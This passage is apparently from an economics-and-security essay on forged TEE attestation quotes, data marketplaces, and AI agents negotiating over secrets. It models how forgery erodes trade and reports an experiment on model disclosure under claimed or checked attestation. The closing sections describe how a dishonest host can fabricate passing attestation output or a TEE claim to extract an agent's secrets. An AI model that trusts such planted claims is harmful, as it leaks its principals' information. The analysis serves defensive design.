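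A receiver can sometimes keep to a rule by limiting what he sees. In Perez-Richet and Skreta's model with secret falsification, he needs to commit only to the test. He sees only a recommendation to approve or reject, and the rejected group contains enough bad cases that he does not want to overrule the recommendation. The marketplace could do the same by having software check the quotes, draw the lots and report only the outcome. For every 100 applicants, the rejected group would contain about 42 good datasets and 50 bad ones. The marketplace would not want to list them if it gained $100 from each good dataset and lost $200 from each bad one.

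This works only if the staff refuse to look at quotes that rejected sellers send them directly. If they accepted such quotes, forgers would send theirs too. Sellers must also believe the lottery is fair. The marketplace could run the software in a TEE and attest it, but because the marketplace owns the machine, it could forge that quote as well.

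## Bargaining on attested claims, including between AI agents

So far every seller has sold at whatever price her quote would bring, because she had no use for the dataset herself. Many real sellers can refuse. For example, a company that trains its own models on its data won't sell if the best offer is too low.

Suppose a dataset is worth t to each of several competing buyers and 0.8t to the seller, with t uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. Every sale creates a gain of 0.2t, so every dataset ought to be sold.

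### When honest sellers can walk away

Without quotes, almost no one would sell. At a price of 0.5, only sellers with datasets worth up to 0.625 would accept, and those datasets are worth about 0.31 on average. Lowering the price drives out the best of the remaining sellers, and the buyer loses money at every price above zero. Economists call this a market for lemons, after George Akerlof's 1970 paper on used cars. *The Market for Lemons and the Regulator's Signalling Problem* (2023) describes how free, trustworthy certificates of quality make everyone except the owners of lemons willing to sell.

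Forgeable quotes give a result between these two. As before, let c be the fixed cost of any forgery and V the highest price that any claim brings. Sellers with t below V − c forge, and sellers with t between V − c and V tell the truth and receive full value. An honest seller with t above V is offered only V. She accepts if her dataset is worth no more than V to her, which is the case when t is at most 1.25V, and otherwise walks away.

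Buyers must still break even on claims above V. The honest sellers who accept V give up (0.25V)²/2 in total, and the forgers receive (V² − c²)/2 more than their datasets are worth. Setting the two equal gives

V²/16 = V² − c²

and so

V = 4c/√15 ≈ 1.03c

At c = 0.5, the top price is about 0.52, compared with 0.625 when sellers had no use for their data. Sellers above about 0.65 decline to sell, and only 1.6 percent of sellers forge.

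The price falls this far because the first departures cause others. If buyers kept paying 0.625, sellers above 0.78 would leave. The datasets behind the remaining top claims would be worth only 0.42 on average. Buyers would then have to cut the price, and more of the best sellers would leave.

Suppose a perfect dataset is worth $10,000 to a buyer and forging an attestation quote costs $5,000. A dataset of quality 0.9 is worth $9,000 to the buyer and $7,200 to its owner, who has a genuine quote attesting to its quality. The best offer she gets is about $5,160, so she keeps the data and the $1,800 gain from trade is lost.

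All sellers stay only if V is at least 0.8, because the best seller's dataset is worth 0.8 to her. If nobody leaves, V = (1 + c²)/2 as before, which reaches 0.8 when c is √0.6, or about 0.77. The next table shows how much of the possible gain from trade the market achieves, before subtracting what forgers spend.

| Forging cost c | Top price | Sellers who walk away | Sellers who forge | Gains from trade achieved |
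|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.10 | 87% | 0.3% | 2% |
| 0.3 | 0.31 | 61% | 1.0% | 15% |
| 0.5 | 0.52 | 35% | 1.6% | 42% |
| 0.7 | 0.72 | 10% | 2.3% | 82% |
| 0.9 | 0.905 | 0% | 0.5% | 100% |

Forgery can therefore be rare and still destroy much of the trade. At c = 0.5, fewer than one seller in fifty forges, but 58 percent of the possible gains disappear. Below c = 0.77, forgery becomes rarer as it gets cheaper, because the price a forger can get also falls. If a marketplace's operators measured the harm by counting fake quotes, they would conclude that the market was working well at c = 0.1, when hardly anyone with good data was still selling.

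Economists have found a similar pattern in theories of counterfeit money. Nosal and Wallace (2007), in *A model of (the threat of) counterfeiting*, found that nobody counterfeits in equilibrium, but that the threat of counterfeiting alone stops money from circulating if fakes are cheap enough to make.

The result depends on how much the seller values her data. If she values it at 0.9t, a forgery must cost about 0.89 before every seller stays. If she values it at 0.5t or less, no seller leaves, whatever a forgery costs, because even a heavily discounted offer is worth more than keeping the data.

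### A threshold in the number of forgers

Walking away also changes the earlier result for markets in which only some sellers can forge. When a tenth of sellers could forge and nobody had a use for her own data, the top price never fell below 0.76, however cheap forgery became. That price is slightly too low for the best sellers here, and their departure starts the same decline. If a share φ of sellers can forge at a cost of c and some sellers walk away, the condition becomes

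V²/16 = φ(V² − c²)

When φ is 10 percent and c is 0.1, the top price is 0.16. Sellers above 0.20 leave the market and 96 percent of the gains from trade is lost, even though fewer than 1 percent of sellers forge.

If φ is below one in sixteen, the equation has no solution, so everyone stays even if forging is free. A published attack that raised φ from 5 to 10 percent could take this market from full trade to almost none. In practice the change would probably be more gradual, because sellers differ in how much use they have for their own data. Still, a marketplace that can keep the share of able forgers low has more reason to do so when its best sellers have alternatives.

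Buyers' pessimism can do similar damage without forgery. *The Price of Anarchy in Markets for Lemons* (Durvasula and Roughgarden, 2026) studies a seller who names a price to a single buyer. In one example, quality is spread evenly from 0 to 1, and the seller learns only whether it is below some low threshold (bad news) or above it (good news). The buyer assumes that anyone willing to sell has had bad news, so he accepts only prices too low for a seller with good news. Sellers with good news therefore keep the item, which confirms the buyer's assumption. If bad news comes one time in ten, this equilibrium achieves less than 1 percent of the possible gains. The example also has better equilibria, which achieve a fixed share of the gains however rare bad news is.

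Quotes partly protect against that kind of collapse. Nobody would pay c to forge a quote for a dataset that sells for less than c, so buyers can believe any claimed value below c. In the table, datasets worth less than 0.5 all sell when a forgery costs 0.5. The protection covers only the cheaper datasets, where there is least to gain from trade.

### Inspecting a secret and forgetting it

The dataset seller needs an attestation quote because she can't let the buyer look at the data before he pays. Kenneth Arrow described the general problem in 1962. A buyer wants to inspect information before paying for it, but once he has inspected it, he already has it.

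*NDAI Agreements* proposes to solve this with AI agents. An inventor and an investor each send an agent into a TEE. The inventor's agent explains the invention and the investor's agent decides what to offer. If they agree, the TEE releases the invention and the payment together. If they don't, it deletes everything, and the investor learns only that there was no deal.

In the model, the invention is worth ω if the two sides cooperate, and the inventor can earn a fraction α₀ of that by herself. An investor who has seen the idea can take it without paying, so without a TEE she tells him nothing, and she earns α₀ω while he earns nothing. Inside a secure TEE, her agent discloses everything and his agent pays θω, where θ is her bargained share. Suppose the invention is worth $1 million and α₀ is 0.4, so she could earn $400,000 alone. If they split the extra $600,000 equally, she receives $700,000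 and he keeps $300,000, so θ is 0.7.

The agents can make mistakes. If the investor's agent is as likely to offer too little as too much, half of all deals fail, because the inventor's agent rejects any offer below θω. The investor also caps his agent's budget, which limits how much he can overpay. When θ is 0.6 and values run from 0 to 1, errors of up to 0.4 in either direction wipe out his average profit without the cap, but with it he can tolerate errors of up to 0.6. *NDAI Agreements* concludes that the arrangement still works when the agents are quite poor. Both sides do still gain on average, but losing half of the deals is a large loss. If the errors are small, the investor could avoid most of that loss by telling his agent to offer slightly more than θω.

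Schlegel and Sun (2025), in *Conditional Recall*, generalize the idea to any agent that can prove it will forget. In one example, a buyer needs to know which of four states the world is in, but the answer affects what he should do in only two of them. In the other two he wouldn't pay for the answer, though he could still pass it on to someone who cares. If he can commit to forgetting whatever he declines to buy, the seller can safely tell him the state. Schlegel and Sun suggest that forgetting could also speed up bargaining, because an agent that forgets past offers can't hold out to build a reputation for toughness.

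In the dataset case, the buyer's agent could read the records directly instead of relying on a test program's score. Its judgment might still be poor, but the seller couldn't sway it with a favorable sample.

Under this arrangement, whichever party doesn't own the machine bears the risk of forgery. If the investor owns it, he can send the inventor's agent a false attestation quote, run the negotiation outside any TEE and keep a copy of everything. If he then declines the deal, the inventor can't tell whether her information was really deleted. If the inventor owns the machine, she can read the investor's budget or replace his agent with one that accepts a bad invention. Both sides would be safer with a host that neither controls.

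### How valuable a secret can be

*NDAI Agreements* assumes that real TEEs are imperfect and limits the value entrusted to them. The secret is split among several TEE providers, so a thief needs k of them to cooperate. (Here k is a number of providers, unrelated to Kartik's lying-cost intensity.) Anyone who breaches a TEE is detected with probability p and, if caught, loses C.

If detections are independent, k conspirators all escape with probability (1 − p)^k. Each then takes ω/k, so none of them gains by conspiring if

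(1 − p)^k × ω/k ≤ (1 − (1 − p)^k) × C

Solving for ω gives the most valuable secret the threat of punishment can protect, which the paper calls Φ:

Φ = kC(1 − (1 − p)^k)/(1 − p)^k

The formula in the paper is correct, but it doesn't follow from the preceding inequality, which contains p^k. The paper has had only one version, dated February 11, 2025, so the error has not been corrected.

| Chance p of detecting a breach | One provider | Three providers |
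|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | C | 21C |
| 0.01 | 0.01C | 0.09C |

Adding providers helps because the conspirators must share the prize while each risks the full penalty, and because a larger group is more likely to be caught. For small p, the limit is roughly k²pC, so three providers protect about nine times as much as one. But when detection is unlikely, the limit is still low.

The earlier $1 billion estimate, for a secret shared among cloud companies, came from a variant of this formula. The variant assumes that conspiracies attract extra attention, so three companies face the detection risk of nine independent breaches. Without this assumption, the formula gives about $340 million, with p at 0.005 and the same $7.5 billion penalty. Two thirds of the estimate therefore comes from an assumption for which the paper has no data.

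According to the paper, an inventor whose secret is worth more than Φ can disclose only a part worth Φ and still do better than if she kept silent. This holds if she can go on using the rest. Suppose the invention is worth $10 million, Φ is $2 million, and the shares are 40 and 70 percent, as before. She receives $1.4 million for the part she reveals and earns $3.2 million on her own from the remaining $8 million. Her total is $4.6 million, compared with $4 million if she reveals nothing. But if the part she reveals is what makes the rest work, she may be left with only the $1.4 million.

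### When one flaw opens several TEEs

The formula assumes that breaches are independent. This is reasonable if the danger is a dishonest employee at each of three cloud companies, but all three companies can run the same Intel chips. Even a mix of Intel and AMD chips has a common weakness, since both makers dropped memory freshness guarantees from their server chips.

Suppose one thief can open all three TEEs with a single flaw and risks detection only once. He doesn't have to share the prize, so the safe value falls to the limit for one provider. At p = 0.5 it drops from 21C to C, and at p = 0.01 from 0.09C to 0.01C. The penalty C is probably smaller too, because an outsider has no cloud business to lose.

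This is close to the worst case. A thief who needs an interposer still has to get into three data centers, so guards and cameras keep the breaches partly independent even when the chips share a flaw. A thief with a stolen attestation key doesn't have to enter any of them. If the inventor's software checks only that each quote is valid, he can sign three quotes with a key from his own machine and receive all three pieces of the secret. To prevent this, her software has to confirm that each quote comes from a machine its provider has registered, using one of the location checks described earlier.

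*NDAI Agreements* lists the security of the hardware as a limitation and suggests adding such checks. They matter most when the investor would otherwise host the negotiation. Suppose attacking his own machine costs him $1,000, and he has a 1 percent chance of being caught and losing $50,000. He gains by cheating whenever the secret is worth more than about $1,500, and almost any invention worth negotiating over is worth more than that. If the attack also took $20,000 of labor, the threshold would rise to about $22,000.

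Some designs place the TEE in this position. *Device-Native Autonomous Agents for Privacy-Preserving Negotiations* (2026) proposes that agents run on their users' own devices, inside TEEs such as Intel SGX or Arm's TrustZone. At the start of each session, the agents exchange attestation reports and compare the code hashes with a public registry, which adds 45 milliseconds. A user who could forge a report could show the registered hash while running a different agent. But the agents check whether a deal is possible by comparing the buyer's highest price with the seller's lowest under encryption, which a forged report wouldn't break, and each learns only yes or no.

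### What AI agents do with an attestation

Even if the TEE is secure, the inventor's agent has to believe that it is. A language model runs the same way on any server and can't sense where it is, so it relies on its prompt and tools for that information.

Bottazzi and Park (2026), in *Security awareness in LLM agents*, tested how models respond to such evidence. They had earlier tried the idea in a relationship-matching app, with unsatisfactory results, and then in the board game Diplomacy, where players negotiate alliances in private. They expected players to form more alliances if failed talks left no trace. Instead, the AI players exchanged fewer messages and formed fewer, weaker alliances. Bottazzi and Park suspected that the models didn't recognize when they were protected.

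In the main experiment, ten models each played an inventor's agent, and a buyer's agent asked for the full technical details of an invention. The prompt summarized *NDAI Agreements* and told the model to balance progress toward a deal against the risk of a leak. In one condition, the prompt said that there was no TEE and that messages might leak. In another, it said that the agent was inside a TEE and described the deletion rule. The last two conditions made the same claim and required the agent to call a tool that checks the attestation, which reported a pass in one condition and a failure in the other. No real TEE was involved. There were ten inventions, and each combination of model, invention and condition was run five times, for a total of 2,000 runs. A judge model scored each reply from 0, for revealing nothing, to 1, for revealing everything.

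| Model | Told there is no TEE | Told there is a TEE | Check passes | Check fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of all ten | 0.303 | 0.445 | 0.468 | 0.091 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.587 | 0.894 | 0.926 | 0.437 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.307 | 0.528 | 0.791 | 0.067 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.184 | 0.237 | 0.640 | 0.091 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.185 | 0.211 | 0.250 | 0.126 |
| GPT-4o | 0.629 | 0.750 | 0.219 | 0.009 |
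| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.294 | 0.569 | 0.163 | 0.010 |

On average, the bare claim raised disclosure by 0.142, and a passing check added only 0.023. A failing check cut disclosure by more than three quarters, and every model disclosed less after a failure than after the bare claim. Bottazzi and Park conclude that current models detect danger reliably but "cannot reliably verify safety", the ability this kind of negotiation needs.

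A passing check had a small effect on average but large effects in both directions on individual models. Seven disclosed more after a pass and three disclosed less. Excluding GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash raises the average from 0.39 to 0.54. Those two models revealed nothing in at least half of their runs with a passing check. This may reflect trouble with the tool as much as distrust of its answer, since their replies might have stopped at the check before getting to the invention.

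### How much a pass should count

A careful agent should show some of the asymmetry. If a dishonest host can forge a pass, a pass is weak evidence, but a failure is stronger evidence because the host has no reason to forge one.

Suppose half of the hosts that claim to run a TEE really do. A genuine TEE passes the check 95 percent of the time, since some honest machines fail for reasons such as old firmware. The table shows the probability that a host's TEE is genuine after a pass or a fail, depending on how many of the false hosts can forge a pass.

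| False hosts that can forge a pass | TEE genuine after a pass | TEE genuine after a failure |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99% | 5% |
| 10% | 90% | 5% |
| 50% | 66% | 9% |
| 90% | 51% | 33% |

When forgery is rare, a pass and a failure move the agent's belief by about the same amount. But if half of the false hosts can forge, a pass raises that belief by 16 percentage points and a failure lowers it by 41, so the agent would be wrong to give the two results equal weight.

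So the averages alone don't show whether the models reasoned well or failed. As long as genuine TEEs pass more often than false ones, a pass should never make a TEE less believable, yet three models became more guarded after a pass. The others varied widely in how much weight they gave a pass. GPT-5.2 also revealed 0.437 of the invention after a failed check, which is hard to defend under any assumption about forgery.

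Disclosure is an imperfect measure of belief, because a small change in belief can justify a large change in what the agent reveals. Suppose the inventor can earn 40 percent of the value alone and 70 percent in a deal, but gets nothing if she discloses to a fake TEE. She should disclose if the chance that the TEE is genuine exceeds 0.4/0.7, or 57 percent. If half of the false hosts can forge attestation, a pass raises her estimate that the TEE is genuine from 50 to 66 percent, and she should go from revealing nothing to revealing everything. If 90 percent can forge it, she should reveal nothing even after a pass. Claude Sonnet 4.6's jump and Claude Opus 4.6's caution could both be reasonable for agents with different views of how common forgery is. The prompt did not specify how common it was, although it did mention that real TEEs are not perfectly secure.

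Bottazzi and Park also describe the models as partly gullible, because an unverified claim was enough to make them disclose more. Whether that description is fair depends on who wrote the claim. In the experiment, it appeared in the system prompt, which normally contains instructions from the person the agent works for. An inventor's agent can reasonably accept the inventor's claims, but it should not accept a claim in a prompt that the investor could have edited.

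The same doubt applies to the tool. When a check passed, the tool returned a few lines of text that listed the quote as valid, the measurement as matching and the machine as "UpToDate", a rating that TEE.fail's forged quotes also received. A dishonest host who runs the agent on an unprotected server can write those lines himself without forging a quote. Nearly every dishonest host can therefore produce a pass for an agent run this way, as in the last row of the table or worse.

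In a better design, the inventor's own computer checks the quote and the machine's location before it sends the agent or the secret. The model then never has to judge its surroundings from the inside, and a host without a valid quote receives nothing to steal. A host with a forged quote still passes these checks, so the inventor has to decide how valuable a secret to send.

Ordinary code can also do the arithmetic. *Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough* (2026) tested ways for AI agents to judge one another over repeated negotiations. In one method, the model only reported how its counterparts had behaved, and a fixed statistical rule turned the reports into a level of trust. The best method varied from model to model, but this one reliably detected the dishonest party in every condition. An inventor's agent could handle attestation the same way. Its rule would take the result of the check,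 the type of host and the current estimate of how many hosts can forge attestations, and return the most valuable secret the agent may disclose. When researchers publish a new attack, the inventor would only have to change one number in the rule, and wouldn't need to rely on the model knowing about the attack.
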